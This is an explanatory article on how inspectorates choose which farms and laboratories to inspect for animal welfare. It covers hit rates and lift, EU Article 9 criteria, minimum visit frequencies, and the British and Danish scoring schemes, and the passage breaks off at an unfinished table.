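# Risk-based targeting of animal welfare inspections

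## What is risk-based targeting, and why do inspectorates use it?

Risk-based targeting of animal welfare inspections is the use of records, such as animal deaths, past violations and complaints, to decide which farms, laboratories and other animal facilities to visit. Inspectorates, the public authorities that check whether people who keep animals obey welfare law, make this decision. A violation is a breach of that law that an inspector has recorded. By targeting the visits available, inspectorates try to find more undetected violations, which are breaches that no inspector has recorded.

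Inspectorates can visit only a small share of farms each year. The Austrian state of Styria had 19,549 livestock farms in 2023, and in 2021 it had 38 official veterinarians to carry out welfare inspections. Austrian law requires an inspection each year on at least 2% of livestock farms. Obenaus, Kuchling and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-based prioritization of official animal welfare inspections using machine learning*, put the resulting workload at around 400 farms a year. At that rate, inspecting every farm once would take about 49 years.

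Great Britain has a similar problem, according to the Animal Law Foundation, a campaign group. For *The Enforcement Problem*, it sent freedom of information requests to local councils, which do most farm welfare inspections there, and calculated that there was one council inspector for every 874 farms in 2023. This ratio is rough. The Foundation added 261 individual employees, some of whom spend very little of their time on animals, to 56 full-time equivalents, which makes the shortage look milder than it is. It also had no staff numbers for the Animal and Plant Health Agency, the central government body that also inspects farms, and this omission makes the shortage look worse. The Foundation found that 7,617 farms in the whole United Kingdom, or 2.53% of the total, had at least one inspection in 2023. The real share was probably a little higher, because some councils did not answer. *Report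 demands animal law enforcement reform* (Webb, 2025) gives the group's figure for 2024 as 2.2%.

An inspectorate that can visit only one farm in forty or fifty has to choose which ones, and it can choose badly. In Ontario, Canada, nearly half of the 113 inspectors at the province's Animal Welfare Services had more than 300 cases a year, against an internal limit of 200, according to CityNews' *Ontario's Animal Welfare Services overworked and underfunded, auditor finds* (2026). Only five inspectors made proactive visits, which the service starts on its own initiative. Western Standard's *Auditor general finds animal welfare inspectors overworked* reports about 315 proactive inspections in 2024 and 2025, the vast majority at pet stores, which the service rates as low risk. One was at a dog-breeding facility and none were on farms, although the service rates both as higher risk. Shelley Spence,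 the auditor general, told the ministry to send those five inspectors to the riskier places, a change that needed no extra staff.

European Union law requires inspectorates to consider risk, but an inspectorate with no such duty would still have a practical reason to check its records before sending inspectors out.

### Five reasons for a visit

Risk accounts for only part of an inspectorate's year. Inspectors arrive at a farm for one of five reasons:

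- random selection, in which the inspectorate picks places by lot, so that each has a known chance of a visit;
- risk-based selection, in which it picks places because records suggest that a violation, or a serious one, is more likely there;
- a complaint, when somebody outside the inspectorate reports suspected mistreatment at a particular address;
- a follow-up, when an inspector goes back to see whether the keeper has put an earlier violation right;
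- a campaign on one theme, when inspectors go to many similar places to check a single requirement.

According to *Managing Animal Welfare in Food Governance in Norway and Sweden*, Sweden's county administrative boards, which enforce welfare law, use the first three. They also make cross-compliance inspections, which check requirements from EU legislation. Farmers who fail these can lose part of an EU subsidy. The term "cross-compliance" refers to what the inspector checks and the penalty for failing, not to how the board chose the farm.

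*Assessment of Welfare Problems in Finnish Cattle and Pig Farms*, which drew on official inspection reports, recommends campaigns on access to summer pasture for dairy cattle, the housing of calves on small farms that keep their cows tied in stalls, and enrichment material on pig farms (things for the pigs to root at and chew). A campaign is a crude form of risk-based selection when the inspectorate picks the theme because such violations are common on that type of farm. It differs from other risk-based selection in that the inspector checks a single issue.

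The mix of regular, follow-up and complaint-driven inspections varies a good deal. *Cattle Cleanliness from the View of Swedish Farmers* covers 371 inspections of Swedish cattle farms, of which 265 were regular, 67 were follow-ups and only 13 began with a report of suspected mistreatment. British councils face more pressure from the public. The Animal Law Foundation counted 2,566 complaints to councils about farms in 2023, and according to Webb, a little over half of all complaints about farmed animals in 2024 led to an inspection.

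Complaints and follow-ups also use up capacity first, since an inspectorate can hardly ignore a report of starving cattle just because the farm has a low risk score. A single site can take up a lot of inspectors' time. Ontario's inspectors visited Marineland, an animal park at Niagara Falls, 286 times between 2020 and mid-2026, or about once every eight days, at a cost of about $2.4 million. Risk-based selection therefore applies only to the remaining capacity, which in Ontario was very small.

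### Base rate, hit rate, lift and sensitivity

Four numbers describe how well a method of choosing farms works. To define them, suppose that a region has 10,000 farms, that 800 of them have an undetected violation, that the inspectorate can visit 400 farms a year, and that a visit reveals every violation on the farm.

The base rate is the share of all places that have a violation. Here it is 800 out of 10,000, or 8%.

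The hit rate is the share of inspections that record at least one violation. If the inspectorate picks its 400 farms at random, it should expect to find violations on about 8% of them, or 32 farms. The actual number could easily be anywhere from 22 to 42 by chance.

Lift is the hit rate of targeted inspections divided by the hit rate of random ones. If the inspectorate uses its records to choose farms and achieves a lift of 3, its hit rate rises from 8% to 24%, and the same 400 visits find about 96 farms with violations.

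Sensitivity is the share of places with violations that a selection method picks out. Random selection picks out 32 of the 800 farms with violations, or 4%. Targeting with a lift of 3 picks out 96, or 12%, which leaves 704 farms with undetected violations.

| How the inspectorate chooses its 400 farms | Hit rate | Farms with violations found | Sensitivity | Farms left undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
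| By lot | 8% | 32 | 4% | 768 |
| From records, with a lift of 3 | 24% | 96 | 12% | 704 |
| With perfect foresight | 100% | 400 | 50% | 400 |

Sensitivity is the share of farms visited multiplied by the lift, so visiting 4% of farms with a lift of 3 gives a sensitivity of 12%. A method can therefore triple an inspectorate's success per visit and still miss 88% of the farms with violations, because the inspectorate makes so few visits. Even perfect foresight would miss half of them, since 400 visits cannot reach 800 farms. The last row also shows the maximum possible lift, which is 12.5 for a base rate of 8% and a hit rate of 100%.

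More visits would raise sensitivity, but less than proportionally. If inspectors visit the most suspicious farms first, each extra batch of visits goes to less suspicious farms, so the lift falls. It reaches 1 when they have visited every farm, because the targeted farms are then the whole population. A claimed lift therefore means little unless the share of farms visited is also known.

The assumption that a visit reveals every violation is probably too optimistic. In the Swedish cattle inspections, inspectors judged at least one animal not clean enough on 183 of the 371 farms, but recorded a violation of the cleanliness rules on only 120. Most of the farms with dirty animals had ten or fewer, so inspectors may have thought the problem too small to record. Whether a violation is recorded therefore depends partly on the inspector's judgement. In the Finnish study, violations were more common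 in some regions than in others, mostly for loosely worded requirements such as an adequate lying area. Differences between inspectors are one possible explanation.

If inspectors in the example notice only three in four violations, random visits find 24 farms with violations and targeted visits find 72. The lift is still 3 because both kinds of visit miss the same fraction. Lift is fairly robust to careless inspection as long as inspectors are equally careless everywhere. If they look harder on farms they already suspect, targeted visits will find more violations for that reason alone, and the lift will make the selection method look better than it is.

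Published hit rates do not show how common violations are across all farms. In Styria, 8.1% of inspection records from 2019 to 2023 showed a welfare deficiency or led to a criminal complaint. In the United Kingdom, about 22% of farm inspections in 2022 and 2023 found that the farmer was not complying with the law. These figures do not show that British farms break the law nearly three times as often, because the inspectors apply different rules and visited farms based on different mixes of random selection, risk and complaints. A council that mostly answers complaints should have a high hit rate even if nearly all the farms in its area are in good order.

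### Four aims of inspection

So far the example has treated all violations as equally serious and finding them as the only purpose of inspection. An inspectorate may want its visits to find violations, prevent the most suffering, deter keepers from breaking the law, and measure how many comply, and the best selection of keepers to visit is different for each of these aims.

An inspectorate that wants to find as many violations as possible should rank farms by the probability of a violation and inspect those with the highest probability first. Lift and hit rate measure success at this aim, and Obenaus and colleagues built a statistical model to rank Styrian farms for this purpose.

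To prevent suffering, an inspectorate has to consider how many animals a violation would affect as well as how likely it is. Suppose one farm has a 30% chance of a violation that would affect ten animals, and another has a 10% chance of one that would affect a thousand. An inspector is more likely to find a violation on the first farm, but an inspectorate that wants to spare animals would choose the second, where the expected number affected is 100 instead of 3. It would also have to consider how bad the harm is, how long it would go on without a visit, and whether an inspector could stop it. When the species differ, animal numbers alone aren't enough to compare farms. The average Austrian farm with cattle has 36 of them and the average farm with chickens has 469, so somebody has to decide how a hen's injury weighs against a cow's. The Finnish study also recommends that inspectorates take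 the season into account when they schedule visits.

Inspections can deter neglect on farms that inspectors never visit, but only if keepers believe that one could come. Strict targeting can weaken that belief. If keepers know which records the inspectorate uses, those with tidy records can conclude that nobody is coming. Random selection gives every farm some chance of a visit. At 2% a year, a farm's chance of at least one visit over ten years is about 18%, which may be too small to change anyone's behaviour. Deterrence also depends on the penalty. According to Animal Law Foundation figures cited by Webb, 2.2% of cases of non-compliance in 2024 ended in prosecution. When detection has so few consequences, better targeting can add only a limited deterrent.

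The Ontario audit shows two of these aims competing. Inspectors put new cases first to get animals out of distress, which is defensible if the aim is to prevent suffering. CityNews reported that their workload then left them little time to lay charges over cases they had already seen. Only 16% of the charges laid over two years under the province's welfare act resulted in a penalty, and the ministry had not looked into why.

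Measuring compliance requires random selection, or at least selection with known chances. If an inspectorate visits the farms that look worst, its results describe only those farms. A statistician can correct for unequal chances if they were recorded. For example, if one farm was three times as likely as another to be visited, its result can count for a third as much. Styria's authorities chose farms partly by risk, partly by professional judgement and partly for convenience, since they could combine a welfare inspection with a check on feed or milk hygiene. Obenaus and colleagues could not reconstruct each farm's chance of selection, so they made no correction and warn against treating the inspected farms as representative of Styria.

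An inspectorate can split its visits between finding violations and estimating their base rate, but it will then find fewer violations. In the invented region, suppose that it picks 100 of its 400 farms at random as a baseline sample, the randomly selected part of a year's inspections from which it estimates how common violations are overall. It targets the other 300 with the same lift of 3. The random visits find about 8 farms with violations and the targeted visits about 72, for a total of 80, compared with 96 if it had targeted all 400. The estimate of the base rate is also imprecise, because with only 100 farms in the sample, a true rate of 8% could easily show up as 3% or 13%.

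## What does EU law require when inspectors choose whom to visit?

The main rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2017/625 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Official Controls Regulation. It governs checks along the whole food chain in ten areas, including animal welfare, food safety and organic labelling. "Official controls" are the inspections, document checks and tests that public authorities use to find out whether operators obey the law. An operator is anyone with duties under that law, such as a farmer, a livestock haulier or a slaughterhouse company. The Regulation does not cover laboratory animals, which have their own directive. Farmers who receive EU subsidies are also subject to a separate set of checks.

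### The factors in Article 9

Under Article 9, inspectorates must perform official controls on all operators "regularly, on a risk basis and with appropriate frequency". They must take account of:

- identified risks, which can come from the animals, the operator's activities, the location, or the products and processes in use. A shed of 30,000 chickens that relies on electric fans is one example, since a power cut on a hot day could kill the flock within hours. A mountain farm that snow cuts off every winter is another;
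- signs that somebody may be misleading consumers, as when a farm sells eggs as free-range although its hens never go outside;
- the operator's past record, such as a violation two years ago for leaving calves without water;
- the reliability and results of checks that operators have made themselves or asked a third party to make, including private assurance schemes where appropriate. If a dairy farm has a good audit report from such a scheme, the inspectorate should consider both the report and how far it can trust the scheme's auditors;
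- any other information that might indicate non-compliance, such as a neighbour's complaint or a slaughterhouse veterinarian's note that a farm's pigs keep arriving with bitten tails.

The last item is broad enough to cover almost any record. The European Union regulation also helps create such records, because it requires official veterinarians at slaughterhouses to check the health and welfare of the animals as well as the safety of the meat. For broiler chickens, a separate directive attaches legal consequences to the death rate.

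The Regulation defines risk as a function of the probability and severity of harm, including harm to animal welfare. An inspectorate that follows this definition should consider how many animals could be harmed as well as how likely a violation is, as in the earlier example of two farms. Past violations, audits and complaints mostly help it judge the probability. To judge the severity, it has to look at how many animals there are and how the farmer keeps them.

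A separate paragraph of Article 9 requires inspectorates to look regularly for intentional violations that operators hide by fraud or deception, again at a frequency that depends on risk. This duty is hard to meet with any method that relies on records. A haulier who falsifies journey times will have a journey log that looks compliant, so the inspectorate needs another source, such as a colleague in another member state, to suspect him.

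An inspectorate also needs to know which operators exist before it can choose whom to visit. Article 10 requires it to keep an up-to-date list of operators, and it may use an existing register set up for another purpose. Operators must give their name, legal form, activities and the places under their control. People who keep animals without registering are missing from the list, so they can't be selected from it, whether by risk or at random.

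### Unannounced visits

Inspectors must normally arrive without notice. The EU regulation allows notice only where it is necessary for the inspection and the inspectorate can justify it, for instance when someone has to gather cattle from a summer pasture before an inspector can examine them. After an announced visit, inspectors may still return unannounced.

Advance notice can affect what inspectors find, since a farmer with two days' warning can clean a pen or move a lame cow. Thomann, Kuntzer and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the use of machine learning algorithms*, allowed for such a difference by giving announced inspections 0.8 of the weight of unannounced ones in a statistical model built from Swiss inspection results. An inspectorate comparing the hit rates of two selection methods would need to check that it gave notice equally often under both.

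Inspectorates must also keep disruption for operators to the necessary minimum, as long as inspections remain effective. This gives some legal support to Styria's practice of combining a welfare inspection with a check on feed or milk hygiene. Combining them saves the farmer a second visit, but it also means that the timetable for milk checks influences which farms get a welfare inspection.

### What changed from the old regulation

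The present rules replaced Regulation (EC) No 882/2004 in December 2019. The 2004 regulation already required regular, risk-based controls that took account of identified risks, the operator's past record, the reliability of the operator's own checks and any information pointing to non-compliance.

The new text added the location of the operator's activities and the risk of misleading consumers. It also names third-party checks and private assurance schemes, and requires inspectorates to consider the results of such checks as well as their reliability. The paragraph on fraud is new, and the definition of risk now explicitly includes animal welfare. The older law used the definition from general food law, which covered only health effects. The rule on notice became slightly stricter, because an inspectorate now has to justify giving notice.

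The reference to assurance schemes is probably the most important of these changes for selecting farms. It gives inspectorates a clear legal ground for visiting scheme members less often, but only if the scheme is reliable, and the Regulation contains no test of reliability.

### Article 21 and animal transport

Article 21 of the European Union regulation contains the special rules for welfare. It requires controls at all relevant stages of the food chain, so an inspectorate can't inspect only farms.

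EU law is far more specific about transport than about farming. Before a long journey (more than eight hours) to another country, officials must check that the animals are fit to travel. For most long journeys with cattle, sheep, goats, pigs and horses, they must also check beforehand that the planned journey is realistic and that the haulier, the vehicle and the drivers have valid papers. If the organiser doesn't correct a fault in the plan, officials must prohibit the journey. Officials at border posts check the animals and the vehicle again. The duty applies to every such journey, so the inspectorate doesn't choose which ones to check. These checks take up the time of official veterinarians, who in many places also inspect farms.

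For farms, Article 21 mostly gives powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can set a uniform minimum frequency of welfare inspections where it considers one necessary. It can also set rules for when inspectors may use specific welfare indicators (measurable signs of how the animals are doing) and how those indicators are designed. Common indicators would make inspection results easier to compare between countries, and an inspectorate could use them to rank farms.

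The Commission did not use that second power, over welfare indicators, between June 2021 and June 2026, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). In that period it used 12 of its 38 powers to adopt supplementary rules under the Regulation. Only one of the resulting acts deals with checks on animal welfare, and it concerns ships that carry livestock. The Commission says of a group of unused powers, including the one over welfare indicators, that it is "continuously assessing the need" for rules, and it wants to keep the powers for another five years.

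### Plans, records and annual reports

Each member state must have a multi-annual national control plan that describes how it organises its official controls and classifies them by risk. It reports the results to the Commission every year. The EU regulation also requires inspectorates to tell the public, at least once a year, how they organise and perform their controls. They must regularly publish the type, number and outcome of the controls, the violations they detected, the cases in which they ordered action and those that led to penalties.

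An outsider can therefore work out an overall hit rate for many inspectorates. Calculating the lift would need separate figures for targeted and random visits, which the Regulation does not require. The Regulation does require a written record of every inspection, with its purpose, methods, outcome and any action the operator must take. An inspectorate could note under "purpose" that it chose the farm at random, but it does not have to record each farm's chance of selection. Obenaus and colleagues lacked this information when they tried to reconstruct how Styria had chosen its farms.

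The Regulation also provides for audits of the inspectorates, under independent scrutiny. An auditor could in principle check whether the selection method works, but would have little to compare its results with if there were no baseline sample.

### What the law leaves open

Article 9 does not rank its factors, so two inspectorates could take account of all of them and still choose different farms. For example, one farm might have 40 cattle and a violation from last year, while another has 2,000 pigs, a clean record and membership of an assurance scheme with weak audits. An inspectorate that gives most weight to past records would visit the cattle farm first, and one that gives most weight to the number of animals would visit the pig farm first. A farmer who felt unfairly singled out would probably find it hard to show that either had broken Article 9, as long as the inspectorate could explain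 its reasoning.

The Regulation also does not set a number of farm visits. It requires inspectorates to have enough suitably qualified staff to work effectively, but it gives no staffing figure and does not define "regularly". At Austria's rate of 2% a year, the average gap between visits is 50 years, longer than most farming careers, and risk-based selection makes it even longer for farms that look safe. It is doubtful whether this counts as regular control of all operators. An inspectorate could reply that welfare inspections are only one kind of official control, and that the same farm also has milk hygiene checks and veterinary inspections at slaughter. That argument is stronger for a dairy farm than for someone who keeps a few ponies. Danish selection practice may also conflict with the EU rules.

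Article 9 also leaves the role of random selection open, since it does not mention it. Choosing every farm at random would ignore the words "on a risk basis", but an inspectorate could reasonably argue that it needs to choose some farms this way, as a baseline sample, to find out what the risks are. Random visits also help with the duty to control all operators, because they reach farms that would never reach the top of a risk ranking.

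### Amendments since 2025

Article 9 still has its original wording in the consolidated text of January 2025. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a package to simplify food and feed law, would amend the Official Controls Regulation but not its rules on selecting whom to inspect. It would mainly change the rules for accrediting laboratories that test samples and for splitting consignments at the border.

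A 1998 directive on farm animal welfare requires farmers to record medical treatments and the number of animals that die. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would delete that requirement because the laws on veterinary medicines and animal health already contain similar ones. Death records are among the most useful information an inspectorate can have. Welfare inspectors would lose nothing if the remaining rules covered the same deaths and the records were as easy for them to see, but the Commission says only that the requirements are similar.

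National governments have backed the deletion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Council targets outdated food plastics laws and farming red tape*, but the package is not yet law. The European Parliament still had to adopt its position when governments agreed theirs on a further part of the package. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* reported that governments hoped for a deal by the end of 2026.

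### Laboratories

Article 34 of Directive 2010/63/EU covers inspections of establishments that breed, supply or use animals for scientific purposes. As on farms, the inspectorate decides how often to inspect based on risk. Its risk analysis for each establishment considers the number and species of animals, the establishment's record of compliance, the number and types of research projects, and any information that might indicate non-compliance. The type of project has no close counterpart on a farm. It matters because a laboratory that studies feeding behaviour and one that performs surgery could hold the same number of rats but cause them very different amounts of suffering.

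Unlike the Official Controls Regulation, the directive sets a minimum. Inspectors must visit at least one third of users each year, and every breeder, supplier and user of non-human primates at least once a year. They must also inspect breeders and suppliers of other species regularly, but the directive sets no minimum share for them.

The annual visits required for primate laboratories take up part of the quota. Suppose a country has 90 laboratories that use animals, nine of them with primates, and the inspectorate must visit at least 30 a year. Nine of those visits go to the primate laboratories, whatever their record, because the law in effect puts species ahead of the other risk factors. That leaves 21 visits for the other 81 laboratories, or about one every four years for each on average, though inspectors should visit some more often and others less, depending on the risk analysis.

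The directive requires only "an appropriate proportion" of laboratory inspections to be unannounced, whereas farm inspections must normally be unannounced. If the Commission has good reason for concern about a country's inspections, it must examine how they work, and the share of unannounced visits is one of the things it considers.

### Checks on farm subsidies

A similar system called conditionality has replaced the cross-compliance inspections described earlier, which could cost a farmer part of an EU subsidy. Conditionality's welfare rules come from the directives on calves, pigs and farm animals in general.

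Regulation (EU) 2021/2116, which has governed these checks since 2023, requires each member state to check at least 1% of recipients on the spot each year. The authorities must use a risk analysis to select the sample and include a random component. The Regulation does not set the size of that component, whereas the previous rules required between 20% and 25% of the minimum sample to be random. Under those rules, a country with 100,000 recipients had to carry out at least 1,000 checks, including 200 to 250 on farms chosen at random.

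That random part could serve as a baseline sample. If the true rate were 8%, 250 random checks would usually give an estimate between 5% and 11%, compared with 3% to 13% for 100 checks. However, the estimate would cover only subsidy recipients, some of whom have no animals.

Since 2024, farms of up to ten hectares have been exempt from these checks and the related penalties. Although area is a sensible measure of how much is at stake for rules about soil or hedges, it is a poor one for animal welfare, because thousands of pigs or chickens can live in a few sheds on two hectares. Small farms can still be inspected under the Official Controls Regulation.

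### National minimums

EU law sets no general number of farm visits, so countries have made their own rules. Austria, for example, requires inspectors to visit 2% of farms a year. In Switzerland, which is outside the EU, Thomann and colleagues report that inspectors must visit each farm at least once every four years.

| Rule | Minimum | Average gap between visits at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Official Controls Regulation, welfare on farms | No figure | Not fixed |
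| Laboratory directive, users of animals | One third a year | 3 years |
| Laboratory directive, primates | Every establishment, every year | 1 year |
| EU subsidy checks | 1% of recipients a year | 100 years |
| Austria | 2% of livestock farms a year | 50 years |
| Switzerland | Every farm, at least every four years | 4 years |

Austria sets a minimum share of farms to visit, 2%, and lets the inspectorate choose which ones, so it can meet the target without ever visiting most farms. Switzerland sets a maximum interval of four years between visits, which guarantees every farm a visit. The inspectorate can then use risk only to decide which farms to visit early in that period and which to give extra visits. Only Austria is bound by the words "all operators regularly", but the Swiss rule fits them much better.

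The Swiss rule would also require Styria to carry out about 4,900 inspections a year instead of about 400, or 129 for each official veterinarian instead of about ten.

More visits can make up for a lack of targeting. In the invented region, an inspectorate that visited a quarter of the farms each year at random would find about 200 of the 800 with violations. The inspectorate that made 400 visits with a lift of 3 found 96. It found far more per visit, but it would have to roughly double its visits, with no fall in lift, to match the other's total.

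## How do inspectorates turn legal criteria into a list of places to visit?

Article 9 lists the criteria an inspectorate must consider but contains no method for turning them into a list of places to visit. Inspectorates usually first rate each place on its records, often with a points score, and then use the ratings to plan visits. They may visit the places with the highest scores, sort all places into classes and visit each class at a fixed interval, or select places at random, with riskier places more likely to be chosen.

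### A points score for three farms

To build a points score, an inspectorate picks factors and converts each farm's records for them into points on a common scale. It then multiplies the points for each factor by a weight that reflects how much that factor should count, and adds up the results.

Suppose an inspectorate gives each farm 0 to 10 points for each of three criteria: past violations, animal deaths and the number of animals. Its staff think past violations are the best guide to what they will find, so they give violations a weight of 3, deaths 2 and the number of animals 1. A cattle farm with 8 points for violations, 3 for deaths and 1 for its number of animals then scores 8 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 31.

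| Farm | Points for violations | Points for deaths | Points for number of animals | Score if number of animals has weight 1 | Score if it has weight 3 | Score if it has weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cattle | 8 | 3 | 1 | **31** | 33 | 34 |
| 500 sheep | 2 | 8 | 4 | 26 | **34** | 38 |
| 2,000 pigs | 0 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 33 | **42** |

With the original weights, the cattle farm comes first and the pig farm last. If the inspectorate instead gives the number of animals a weight of 4, the order reverses. With a weight of 3, the sheep farm leads by one point and the other two tie. An inspectorate with time for only one visit would therefore choose a different farm under each weighting, even though the farms' records haven't changed.

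Past inspection results can help set some weights, because they show how often farms with earlier violations have new ones. They can't determine how much 2,000 pigs should count relative to 40 cattle, because that depends on what the inspectorate wants its visits to achieve.

An inspectorate could also multiply the scores instead of adding them. The Official Controls Regulation defines risk as a function of probability and severity, and one natural reading is that risk is their product. If violations and deaths stand for probability and the number of animals for severity, the cattle farm gets 30 × 1 = 30, the pig farm 6 × 9 = 54 and the sheep farm 22 × 4 = 88. The sheep farm ranks first by a clear margin because it scores fairly high on both factors. When scores are added, a very large farm can reach the top of the list on size alone, even if almost nothing in its records suggests a violation.

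### From scores to visits

The invented region from earlier has 10,000 farms, 800 of them with an undetected violation, and 400 visits a year. Suppose 1,000 farms have high scores and 240 of these (24%) have a violation. Of the other 9,000 farms, 560 (about 6%) have one.

With a ranked list, the inspectorate sorts the farms by score and uses its 400 visits on those with the highest scores. This finds the most violations if the scores predict violations well, but a farm outside the top 400 has no chance of a visit. Unless a visit changes a farm's score, the inspectorate will go to the same 400 farms next year.

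Sorting farms into risk classes avoids this because every class has a set interval between visits. If the high-scoring farms are visited every four years, they take up 250 visits a year. The remaining 150 visits are enough to reach each of the other farms once every 60 years.

In a weighted lottery, the inspectorate could give each high-scoring farm six tickets and every other farm one. There would be 15,000 tickets for 400 visits, so each year a high-scoring farm would have about a 16% chance of a visit and any other farm about a 2.7% chance.

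| Rule | Visits to high-scoring farms | Visits to other farms | Farms with violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lottery | 40 | 360 | 32 |
| Ranked list | 400 | 0 | 96 |
| Risk classes, 4 and 60 years | 250 | 150 | 69 |
| Weighted lottery, 6 tickets to 1 | 160 | 240 | 53 |

The weighted lottery finds fewer violations than the risk classes here only because it gives each high-scoring farm just six tickets. With 15 tickets each, it would divide the visits as the classes do and find as many violations.

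Visits would still be easier for farmers to predict with fixed intervals than with a lottery. A farmer who knows that his class has a four-year interval, and who had a visit last spring, can expect to be left alone for some time, but in a lottery he can't. A lottery also lets the inspectorate know each farm's chance of selection, so it can correct for the unequal chances and estimate the base rate.

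Fixed intervals also create a fixed workload, whether or not there are staff to do it. British food hygiene inspection sorts food businesses into classes from A (highest risk) to E, and when there are too few staff, the backlog falls on the lowest classes. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on Official Controls performed in Great Britain*, councils in England carried out 99% of the checks due at A-rated businesses between October 2023 and March 2024, 84% at C-rated ones and 26% at E-rated ones. These priorities are sensible, but they make the official interval for an E-rated business a poor guide to when an inspector will come.

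### Great Britain's points score of 2007

The British government has published a complete points table for farm welfare. Defra's *Consultation on reforming the GB Animal Welfare Inspection Regime* (2011), from the ministry responsible for farming, describes how a forerunner of the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) chose which recipients of EU farm subsidies to inspect for welfare. The agency had to inspect at least 1% of recipients a year. It chose 20% of those it inspected at random and the other 80% by their points score. In England it made just over 540 such inspections in 2010, so about 110 of the farms were chosen at random.

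The agency kept separate scores for calves, pigs and other livestock. Defra traces the method to the Sparre-Andersen model from insurance mathematics, but every weight was 1, so an inspector could have calculated a farm's score on paper.

| Record | Points |
|---|---|
| **Worst rating in the last three welfare inspections** | |
| A: complies with the law and with official welfare codes | −100 |
| B: complies with the law | 0 |
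| C: does not comply | 50 |
| D: unnecessary pain or distress | 100 |
| No inspection on record | 0 |
| **Years since the last welfare inspection** | |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 5 or more, or no inspection on record | 100 |
| **Cattle death rate (calf score only)** | |
| Among the lowest quarter of farms | −30 |
| Any other rate, or no data | 0 |

The maximum score was 200, for a D-rated farm that no inspector had visited for five years. A calf farm with an A rating from the previous year and few cattle deaths got the minimum of −130. The death rate could only lower a farm's score, so a farm with the worst losses in the country got the same 0 points for it as an average one.

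A farm that no welfare inspector had ever visited scored 100, the same as a farm where inspectors had found animals in unnecessary pain or distress a year before. A farm that had broken the law three years before scored 90. The time factor made the score work partly as a rota, moving farms up the list the longer they went without a visit.

In 2010 the agency dropped the time factor, after evidence that it was not a good indicator of risk. That makes sense if the aim is to find violations. However, a farm without a record then kept scoring 0, so an inspector would probably visit only through the random fifth or after a complaint. The change also left only four possible scores for pigs and other livestock. Many farms must have tied, and an agency then needs another rule, such as drawing lots, to choose between them.

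Defra pointed out another flaw. Because only the worst rating counted, a farm with three D ratings in a row scored the same as one that had a D two years ago and two A ratings since. The ministry proposed to revise this factor and to give members of assurance schemes a negative score. It also listed five further kinds of information to test:

- compliance with other subsidy rules, such as those on identifying cattle;
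- illegal movements of animals;
- membership of a herd health scheme;
- findings from slaughterhouses after the animals' death;
- membership of a supermarket's own scheme.

It would add a factor only if robust evidence linked the factor to welfare compliance. This is a stricter standard than Article 9 sets, since an inspectorate can satisfy the Article by taking account of a factor without testing whether it predicts anything.

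The score covered only subsidy recipients. Of the keepers England's payments agency inspected in 2010, 85% of those with cattle and 74% of those with sheep received subsidies, but the share was lower among those with pigs or poultry. The farms with the most animals per shed were therefore the most likely to be missing from the list. By then, EU law allowed the authorities to select from all livestock farms, which would have raised the number selected in Great Britain from 850 to 1,500, but none of the British payment agencies had done so.

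It is hard to judge from the published totals how well the score worked. APHA reported 2,671 cross-compliance inspections in 2015 and 1,950 in 2019, but these totals combine risk-based and random selections. APHA's *Provision of requested information* (2018) shows that the agency also counted some visits that followed complaints.

### What replaced the British score

After the United Kingdom left the EU, England ended cross-compliance at the end of 2023, so the yearly selection of 1% of subsidy recipients lost its purpose there. APHA still makes proactive visits. In *Livestock*, a written answer to Parliament, the Defra minister Angela Eagle (2025) said that the agency chooses farms by factors such as previous non-compliance, the frequency of inspections and death rates. These are close to the three factors of 2007, and the frequency of inspections looks much like the time factor that the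 agency dropped in 2010. As the example of the three farms shows, nobody can reconstruct a selection from its factors without knowing their weights.

The main addition since 2011 is information from slaughterhouses. The UK government reported that in 2023 the authorities used data from the two food standards agencies, whose staff check animals at slaughter, to refine their selection of farms. In 2024/25 the FSA, the agency for England and Wales, referred 4,464 on-farm or transport welfare violations to APHA and local councils, up from 3,556 the year before.

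APHA could not follow up that many referrals with its own visits. In 2023 it made 1,381 visits, covering 3,001 herds and flocks (Eagle, 2025, in *Farms and Slaughterhouses*). Some referrals concern hauliers, and councils deal with others, but the agency clearly has to choose among reports before it ranks farms that nobody has reported.

When British officials receive a complaint, a veterinary risk assessment determines how soon they visit, according to the UK government's *Animal welfare on farms inspection*. The target is 24 hours if the complaint alleges unnecessary suffering. Inspectors also visit farms after a fire or flood, and an APHA inspector who is already on a farm for a tuberculosis test may ask the farmer to agree to a welfare inspection as well. This saves a journey, but it makes inspections more likely on cattle farms in areas with frequent testing.

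Wales has its own new subsidy scheme, and the Welsh Government's *When the inspector calls* (2026) provides for inspecting a representative sample of farms each year. Such a sample is better for measuring compliance than for finding the worst farms.

### Denmark's random and risk-based controls

Denmark has used random and risk-based selection side by side, each for a separate purpose. *Dyrevelfærd i Danmark* (2021), the annual welfare report of the Danish Veterinary and Food Administration (Fødevarestyrelsen), describes three kinds of planned control in 2020.

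For the "zero-point" control, a baseline sample, the authority picked herds at random to get a general picture of how well keepers of a given type of animal obeyed the rules. It changed the species from year to year.

In the prioritised control, it picked herds by risk. The criteria also changed each year, and in 2020 they included:

- the number of animals slaughtered at home;
- herd size;
- how out of date the herd's last inspection was;
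- earlier sanctions.

Another possible criterion was the use of antibiotics above a set limit. The authority did not explain its interest in home slaughter, but the reason may have been that no official veterinarian at a slaughterhouse sees an animal killed at home. Denmark also used time since the last inspection, which Britain had dropped ten years earlier as a poor predictor. The two decisions are compatible if the Danish authority wanted to reach herds that had not been inspected for a long time as well as those likely to have poor welfare.

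Campaigns were the third kind. Between February and July 2020, inspectors made 150 visits to cattle herds to check how farmers treated sick and injured animals and how they used medicines. The authority chose this theme because it had often led to sanctions in earlier inspections.

In both the zero-point and prioritised controls, inspectors arrived unannounced and checked welfare, use of medicines, health and hygiene, and the marking and registration of animals. The two hit rates are therefore comparable in principle, although the authority's main table for 2020 combines the results for all 835 herds and holdings.

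### The current Danish scheme

The authority has since reorganised its inspections. Fødevarestyrelsen's *Dyrevelfærd i Danmark* (2025), which covers 2024, divides them into eight kinds.

| Kind of control | What triggers it |
|---|---|
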